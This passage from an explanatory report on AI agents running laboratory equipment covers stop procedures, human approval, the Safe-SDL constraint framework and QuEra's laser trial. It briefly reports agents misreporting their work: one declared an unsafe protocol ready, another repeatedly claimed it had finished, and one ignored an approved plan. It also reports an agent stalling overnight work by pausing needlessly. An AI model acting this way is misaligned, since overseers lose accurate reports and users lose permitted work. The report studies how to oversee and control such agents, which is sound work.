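The right way to stop depends on the step. It is usually safe to switch off a heater, but not the cooling for a reaction that produces heat. In the University of Washington's PCR project, the researcher can tell the system to end the run early, and it then halts the reaction and holds the samples at 4 degrees Celsius. This is much better than cutting the power and leaving the samples in a hot block. For an arm carrying an open vial, the safest response may be to finish putting the vial in its rack if the path is still clear.

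Even a safe stop can ruin an experiment. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, says an error during an overnight cell culture run could set a laboratory back by months. The company has used the Model Hardware Standard to demonstrate automatic recovery from an error. This could save samples when the cause is simple, such as misplaced labware, but automatic recovery can also make a physical problem worse, as the bubbles at Genentech showed.

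A laboratory can decide on these responses before the run, while there is time to think. Each step would have its own instructions for stopping, such as where to put the vial and what to leave switched on. Few of the systems described here have such instructions. RABIT, for example, responds to every violation in the same way.

### What human approval adds and costs

A person can consider things that device limits don't cover, such as whether a measurement is worth using up the last of a sample. People also notice when an agent has stopped making progress. Wang and colleagues' agent repeatedly declared that it had finished improving the ion experiment when it had only reached the limit of its method, and the operator had to direct it to a different one. When the team later asked the same model each scientific question separately, it answered correctly, so the agent had the knowledge but had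 failed to use it at the right time.

That guidance improved the experiment but was not needed to keep the equipment safe. An operator who gives an agent good scientific advice may still approve a harmful setting because its effect isn't clear from the request. "Set channel 4 to 0.8" is much harder to assess than "raise the laser to 80 percent of its maximum power with the sample in place". *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that the approver needs the relevant evidence, enough time, an understanding of the alternatives and a real ability to refuse.

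What the person approves also matters. Approving a plan achieves little if the agent then ignores the plan, as Claude did in the laser test. Wang and colleagues' tokens attach the approval to the command itself, so the agent has to ask again if it changes the command.

Approving every command would be slow. Bai and colleagues' quantum-dot experiment used 236 commands for the liquid handler alone. A person spending 30 seconds on each would need about two hours to approve them, and would probably stop reading carefully long before finishing. Waiting for approval can also stall a run. In QuEra's trial, Claude often paused for confirmation at night, when nobody was there to give it.

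It makes more sense to ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or outside an agreed range. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* suggests approving a procedure and a budget of materials in advance, then involving a person before the agent departs from either. A budget of two plates of dye would have let Carnegie Mellon's agent repeat its experiment without asking. With patient tissue, the budget might be one plate, and the agent would need approval before discarding it.

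The system must also do something safe while it waits for a person to approve a command. Waiting is harmless when the samples are in a refrigerator, but a reaction may go too far in the ten minutes it takes someone to answer. When a delay could do harm, the request needs a deadline and a default action, such as cooling the mixture if nobody replies within two minutes.

### Safe-SDL's proposed boundaries

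*Safe-SDL* proposes a way to combine many of these safeguards. A laboratory would first set limits on the system, such as maximum temperatures, permitted combinations of chemicals and areas that the arm may not enter. Each limit would become a mathematical constraint on the state of the laboratory. The agent could propose any command, but a separate program would refuse those that would violate a constraint.

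A fixed limit may react too late for something that changes continuously, like temperature. A reactor that is heating quickly can overshoot its maximum even if the heater switches off exactly at the limit. *Safe-SDL* therefore uses control barrier functions, which restrict how fast the system may approach a boundary. Let *h* be the remaining safety margin. In its simplest form, the rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

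where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller.

Suppose a reactor's temperature *T* must stay below 80 degrees Celsius, so *h* = 80 − *T*, and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60 degrees the margin is 20, and the temperature may rise by at most 2 degrees per minute; at 78 degrees, it may rise by only 0.2. If the agent requests 5 degrees per minute at 60 degrees, the controller reduces the rate to 2. It always chooses the permitted command closest to the one the agent requested, so a safe request goes through unchanged.

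The guarantee depends on the controller having enough influence over the process. If the reaction at 78 degrees is heating itself by 3 degrees per minute and the cooling system can cool it by only 1, the temperature will rise by 2 degrees per minute whatever the controller does. The guarantee also depends on the thermometer being accurate. If it reads 5 degrees too low, the controller may let the real temperature approach 85. *Safe-SDL* describes its layers of protection as independent, but several of them could use the same wrong reading.

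The framework treats each operation as a transaction, an idea taken from databases. The system records the request, reserves the devices, simulates the operation, tests the result against the boundaries, carries it out and confirms the outcome. Reserving the devices would prevent two agents from sending plates to the same reader. If a step fails, the system aborts and rolls back, but a laboratory can't undo an operation once it has mixed or used up a sample. Direct execution omits the simulation, so the full procedure doesn't apply to it, although a laboratory could still use the other steps.

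*Safe-SDL* adds six levels of autonomy, from full manual control to complete independence. A laboratory would move from constant human monitoring to independent work within strict boundaries only after a period without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations. An incident would move it back. This approach is sensible, but hundreds of operations may be too few for dangerous work, because after 300 without an incident the true risk could still be about 1 percent per operation.

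The *Safe-SDL* framework is much less tested than RABIT or the trapped-ion filter. Its main example is an agent that proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts the temperature would spike to 300 degrees, the system rejects the command, and the agent instead proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but gives no date or measurements, so it is better to treat the example as an illustration.

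The paper also cites poor results on LabSafety Bench as support for its approach. Those results are a reason not to rely on a model's judgement, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the proposed boundaries would stop the model's mistakes. The published framework is version 1.0, which leaves results from deployments to future versions.

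## When is it reasonable to skip the simulation?

A laboratory that already has device limits and a runtime monitor still has to decide whether to simulate each protocol before running it, and the answer depends on the work. A robot arm taking a new path past glassware can do expensive damage in one movement, whereas an agent tuning a laser may be able to make thousands of bad choices and lose only a few seconds on each.

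### The case for working on live equipment

Some laboratory physics is hard to simulate. When a robot arm tips a beaker back to end a pour, some water still lands in the dish below. The amount depends on the spout, the tilt and the speed of the flow, so a laboratory would probably have to measure it on the bench before a simulation could predict it, and would then already have the number it needed.

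A digital twin also takes time to build and keep accurate. In the *LabApprentice* experiments, which a team at the University of Notre Dame published in November 2026, an operator moved the cup, the hot plate or the dishes between runs, and each move would have made a twin out of date. The hot plate had no computer interface, so the arm turned a knob to set the temperature while a camera read the display. To simulate this, the team would have needed a virtual knob that turned like the real one.

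Real equipment can also reveal facts that nobody knew to put in a simulation. QuEra, which let an agent work on one of its lasers, calls the live testbed the biggest single reason for its results. Bai and colleagues learned only from physical trials that their magnets released a drawer too early.

### The case for a compulsory simulation

Delley and colleagues at Google take the opposite position and require every block of commands to pass a simulation first. This rule can be justified even if the simulation models only the equipment's shapes, because it takes a few minutes to find a closed lid in simulation, while hitting the lid with a real arm may ruin a thermocycler.

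A stronger argument against making simulation optional is that someone would have to judge that a protocol is safe without it, and neither models nor people do this reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared its own PRISM protocol ready when the protocol still sent plates into closed devices, and an expert reviewing AutoLabs' work did not notice that stirring commands were missing. People are also most tempted to skip a check when they are in a hurry, which is when they are most likely to make mistakes.

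Requiring simulation has its own problems. People may treat a pass as proof of safety, although a digital twin that doesn't model liquids will miss a tenfold error in volume. The requirement also stops any work that uses a device without a simulator, such as the centrifuges in LabCompiler's catalogue. The trapped-ion laboratory at Duke University refers such cases to a person, which is a sensible compromise.

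The two sides are partly talking about different errors. People who want a simulation worry mainly about collisions, while the best examples of learning on live equipment involve liquids, friction and light. The choice is hardest when a mistake could do serious damage, a digital twin would predict it, and no simpler check would stop it.

### QuEra's laser trial

QuEra builds quantum computers that use lasers to control individual atoms. Feedback holds, or "locks", each laser at its target frequency to within roughly one part in a trillion. Vibration or a change in temperature can break the lock, and the computer then has to stop.

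Restoring the lock is difficult because the laser settles only at certain frequencies, called modes. After a large disturbance it may settle in the wrong one, where it is stable and appears to be locked. Fine adjustments can't bring it back. An operator has to sweep a coarse control far enough to leave the wrong mode, ease off quickly to catch the right one, and compare the result with an absolute wavelength reference. This takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes and has sometimes meant driving to the laboratory at night.

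QuEra's specialists had already written a recovery script that followed the steps a person would take, in a fixed order. According to noze's summary of the longer account that accompanied Anthropic's announcement, the script worked 58 percent of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

In 2026 the company gave the same problem to Claude through the Model Hardware Standard, on a dedicated testbed with about $0.7 million of equipment. People set limits on what the agent could do. Four instances of Claude worked in a loop. One proposed an improvement, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the live laser, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. The loop ran hundreds of times overnight with nobody present. By morning, recovery took about six seconds and succeeded in 96 percent of the development tests.

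Claude replaced the fixed sequence with a decision tree. The new script first reads the instruments to identify the type of disturbance. If the frequency has barely moved, it adjusts only one or two controls.

QuEra then tested the finished script without the agent. The team caused seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, and gave the script no advance information about which kind it would be. The script restored the correct lock in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3 percent. Easier recoveries took between 0.9 and 5.4 seconds, and the hardest took about 10 to 14 seconds. At the old script's success rate, about 406 of the trials would have succeeded.

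All five failures had the same cause, a condition of the test rig. Each time, the script correctly reported that it had not recovered the lock, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. Over the weeks of the pilot, in a working laboratory with people walking past, the laser also jumped to a wrong mode 43 times by itself and recovered automatically every time.

These trials show that the script is reliable on this testbed. They don't measure how safely the agent behaved while writing it, because the agent took no part in them.

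### Twelve thousand settings on a live laser

The second half of the trial is better evidence about the agent because Claude stayed in control this time. QuEra asked it to improve the lock by adjusting 12 feedback settings that affect one another, which a specialist usually does by eye. Claude tried settings on the live laser and recalculated the full noise spectrum after each change.

Claude made about 12,500 evaluations. Some settings caused a loss of lock, and the system detected this and went back each time. No setting made the laser jump to another mode. If the evaluations were independent, this would put the risk of a jump below about 1 in 4,000 per evaluation. That estimate applies only within the bounds QuEra had set and to the kinds of settings Claude tried.

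Before the tuning, the unattended laser lost its lock 1.6 times an hour. Afterwards, it ran for about 19 hours without losing lock. At the old rate, it would have lost lock about 30 times, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

QuEra also compared Claude's settings with a specialist's manual tuning, using an instrument that was not used in the search. The two sets of settings performed equally well across most of the spectrum. But the specialist's settings left a resonance near 220 kilohertz, where the feedback was adding noise, and Claude's settings reduced that resonance about a thousandfold. The instruments people normally watch during tuning don't show it. A simulation built from what the specialist knew would probably have left it out too, which is a strong argument for searching on the real device.

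Claude later tuned the laser at a second wavelength in one unattended night, after the first had taken weeks.

### Where the accounts differ

QuEra and Anthropic agree on the 99.3 percent figure but disagree on whether the original script took weeks or months to write, which affects how much work the agent appears to have saved.

The figures for the tuning also differ. QuEra reports that residual frequency noise fell by a factor of five, while the longer account reports that an error signal fell by a factor of ten, from 15.7 millivolts to 1.55. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* suggests that these may be two different quantities, so both figures could be right. QuEra also reports about 12,500 evaluations, while the longer account reports 363 experiments over 16 hours. If both describe the same work, each experiment contained about 34 evaluations on average.

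QuEra (2026) says in a press release that engineers reviewed every step, but the agent worked through the night with nobody there, so they must have reviewed at least some steps after the laser had carried them out. Reviewing steps afterwards is reasonable when a bad step can be reversed, but it would not protect against a step that breaks something.

Both companies also have a commercial interest in these results. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* notes that the trial covered only one subsystem and that QuEra published no test results for any other.

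### Why the laser was a good candidate

Most of Claude's mistakes on the testbed were easy to undo. When a bad setting lost the lock, the system restored the previous one and the search continued. The same mistake would matter more on a working computer. QuEra explains that if a laser slips during a calculation lasting hours or days, the result may be beyond repair. Working on a separate testbed was therefore one of the most important safeguards.

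Fast measurements also helped, because Claude could see the effect of each change before making another. An agent that changes the conditions of a cell culture may wait days for a result and could spoil many more samples in the meantime. The wavelength reference was also reliable, so a stable laser in the wrong mode could not be mistaken for a success.

The limits in the hardware interface mattered too. A mistake inside them could waste time, but Claude could not go beyond them.

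Finally, if an agent's experiments produce an ordinary script that runs without the agent, the risk of letting it experiment is limited to the development period. The recovery program that QuEra plans to use on its working machines is a script of this kind. Engineers can read it, test it hundreds of times and know that it will follow the same rules next month. Anthropic describes Claude taking a similar approach to aligning a laser beam. Claude made small adjustments, watched the beam through a camera, and then wrote a script that performs the whole alignment with one command. QuEra's tuning process still needs the agent each time it runs.

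### Nights spent waiting for approval

At night, Claude paused for confirmation before any action it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused until morning. At a rate of 363 experiments in 16 hours, a ten-hour pause would mean about 227 fewer experiments.

The team still preferred an agent that was too cautious over one that was not cautious enough. This makes sense because Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. If a part had worked loose, for example, Claude might have kept changing the settings to compensate.

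Many of the pauses probably protected very little, since the limits were already in force and a lost lock took seconds to restore. Approving a range of settings each evening would have prevented them. A simulation would have prevented them only if the agent had treated a successful simulated run as permission to continue.

### What LabApprentice learned by pouring

*LabApprentice* tested a harder case, in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs for a robot arm on a bench with liquids, a glass beaker and a hot plate. The agent had no demonstrations or simulated practice. After each run, it saved its programs, notes and measurements for the next one. Before reading an instrument to check a step, it had to record what it believed had happened, so that the reading could disprove that belief.

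One task was to pour the same mass of water into each of two dishes on a balance. With a target of 4.0 grams, anything from 3.5 to 4.5 counted as a success. The agent got one dish wrong in each of the first three runs. In the third, it noticed that about 0.8 grams landed in the dish after it told the arm to stop, so it stored a rule to stop 0.8 grams early, at 3.2.

In the fourth and fifth runs, the agent used this rule and filled every dish correctly in a single pour. In the fifth, it measured a larger delay and raised the margin to 1.2 grams. A fixed margin from a simulation might not have been enough, because the margin needed varied even between runs on the same bench.

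The fifth run took 22 minutes of the agent's and robot's time. A control run with the same target but no stored programs or notes took 79 minutes and met only one of its three criteria. The model cost $5.59 to use with the stored material and $31.00 without it.

The last task combined these skills to make an electrically conductive gel, which took about four hours. The agent mixed the ingredients, poured them into two molds, heated them and measured the results. At one point it believed the gripper was holding a lid, but the camera images showed the lid on the bench. The agent picked it up again and lifted it slightly to test the grip before continuing. The two gels had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, compared with 0.71 for a gel the team made by hand from the same recipe.

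### Safeguards and losses on the bench

Even without a simulation, a separate program, which the agent was told not to edit, checked every movement of the arm. The program blocked any movement that was faster than 30 degrees per second, went beyond the arm's joint limits, or had a starting position more than 2 degrees away from the measured one. It also accepted a stop command at any time.

The program could keep the gripper's tip above a minimum height and outside boxes drawn around obstacles, but the agent supplied the boxes. If the agent left out the beaker or put its box in the wrong place, the program could allow a collision. A laboratory that wanted an independent limit would have to define the boxes itself. The program also didn't limit the gripper's force, and the gripper closed at full strength until it reached its commanded position.

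An operator was at the bench throughout. Over 18 runs, the agent asked for help 42 times. Sixteen requests were for cable changes that the task assigned to a person, and eight were for cleaning up or refilling. The team also corrected the agent's written notes between runs, but not its programs.

The losses were small. In one run, the operator twice emptied an overfilled dish so that the agent could try again. In the calibration run that the operator stopped, the agent had cracked one of the plastic molds.

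The agent practised with water and salt solution before it handled the conductive polymer, which helped to keep the losses small. The team also did not repeat the gel task with an inexperienced agent because the materials cost too much. Other laboratories could likewise let an agent make its early mistakes with water and plastic dishes.

The team ran each condition only once, with one model, one bench and one operator, so the results don't give a reliable failure rate. They also don't show that live practice is better than simulated practice, because no version of the agent practised in a simulation first. In the TwinBridge experiments, robots that had trained in a twin needed less practice on the real equipment. Even if a twin could not have predicted the last drops of water, it might have prevented some of *LabApprentice*'s wasted attempts.

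### Does a simulation pay for itself?

A simple calculation can help a laboratory decide. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let *p* be the chance that a run contains a damaging error, *L* the average loss from such an error, and *d* the share of these errors that the simulation catches. The simulation then saves an average of

*d* × *p* × *L*

per run. Suppose that 5 percent of runs contain a damaging error, the average loss is $20,000, and the simulation catches 70 percent of the errors. It saves 0.7 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $700 per run. If each check costs $50 in computing and staff time, the net saving is $650. A twin that cost $30,000 to build pays for itself after 47 runs.

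The answer changes quickly with the chance of an error and the size of the loss:

| Chance of a damaging error | Average loss | Saving per run | Net saving after a $50 check | Runs needed to recover $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | $700 | $650 | 47 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $140 | $90 | 334 |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $14 | −$36 | Never |
| 5% | $1,000 | $35 | −$15 | Never |
| 0.1% | $500,000 | $350 | $300 | 100 |

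Direct execution is cheaper in the third and fourth rows, where damage is either very rare or fairly cheap. A rare error can still justify a twin if the equipment is expensive enough, as in the last row. With these costs, the check is worth running only if *p* × *L* is more than about $71. If an error occurs in 5 percent of runs, the loss must be at least $1,429.

A twin saves less if a cheaper check already catches many of the same errors. Suppose that, of 100 damaging errors, a static check catches 60 and the twin catches 70, but the static check has already found 55 of those 70. The twin then adds only 15. In the first row of the table, its saving falls from $700 to $150 per run, and it needs 300 runs to pay for itself instead of 47. A laboratory should usually write the simple rules about lids and volumes before it builds a twin.

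Keeping the twin accurate also costs money. If remeasuring the bench costs $1,000 and has to be done after every 25 runs, it adds $40 to each run. This added cost makes little difference in the first row, where the twin now pays for itself after 50 runs. In the second row, it takes 600 runs instead of 334.

The same approach explains why simulating each of QuEra's tuning steps first would have made little sense. At $50 each, 12,500 checks would cost $625,000, almost as much as the equipment. An automatic simulation could be far cheaper, but it would also have saved very little. If a lost lock wastes 15 seconds and the testbed's time is worth $200 an hour, each loss costs about 83 cents. This excludes damage to the laser, which the enforced limits were there to prevent.

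The least certain number in any real calculation is likely to be *p*, since laboratories rarely publish accident rates. Even 60 runs without damage are compatible with a true risk of about 5 percent per run. A laboratory that doesn't know its error rate should therefore try several values of *p* and see whether the decision changes.

An average loss can also mislead. A 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a $700,000 instrument has an expected cost of $700 per run, but a small laboratory might never be able to replace the instrument. Some harms, such as injuring someone or destroying a patient's only tissue sample, don't belong in this calculation. The laboratory should prevent them even if the check costs more than it saves.

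### Choosing between simulation and direct execution

Reversibility is the first thing to consider. An agent can reasonably explore on live equipment if every likely mistake can be undone quickly, as with the settings of QuEra's laser. Using up a sample cannot be undone, but may be acceptable if the sample is water or dye and more is readily available. The assessment has to cover the whole step, because a reversible setting can have an irreversible effect, as when turning up a heater damages a protein.

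The value at risk includes everything a mistake could damage. For example, an arm carrying a cheap plastic dish may pass over an expensive detector. Removing the detector from the bench, or practising on a separate testbed, may reduce the risk more than a better simulation would.

If an arm has followed the same fixed route hundreds of times and the bench has not changed, simulating the route again adds little, though the software should still confirm that the doors are open and the destination is empty. A newly planned path has no such record, so it is usually worth simulating before the first run, especially near glass or other robots.

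A simulation is useful only if it accurately predicts the particular error the laboratory wants to avoid. A digital twin that reliably predicts collisions may still simulate a pour inaccurately, so a laboratory may simulate the transfer across the bench and work out the pour on the real equipment.

Running a step without simulating it also requires limits that the agent cannot change or bypass, and these must cover the specific accident the laboratory wants to prevent. A current limit can protect a laser, but it can't stop an arm from hitting a shelf, and an obstacle map written by the agent may contain the same mistake as the movement it is meant to check. If the agent's own judgement is the only protection against serious damage, the laboratory should simulate the step first or have a person carry it out.
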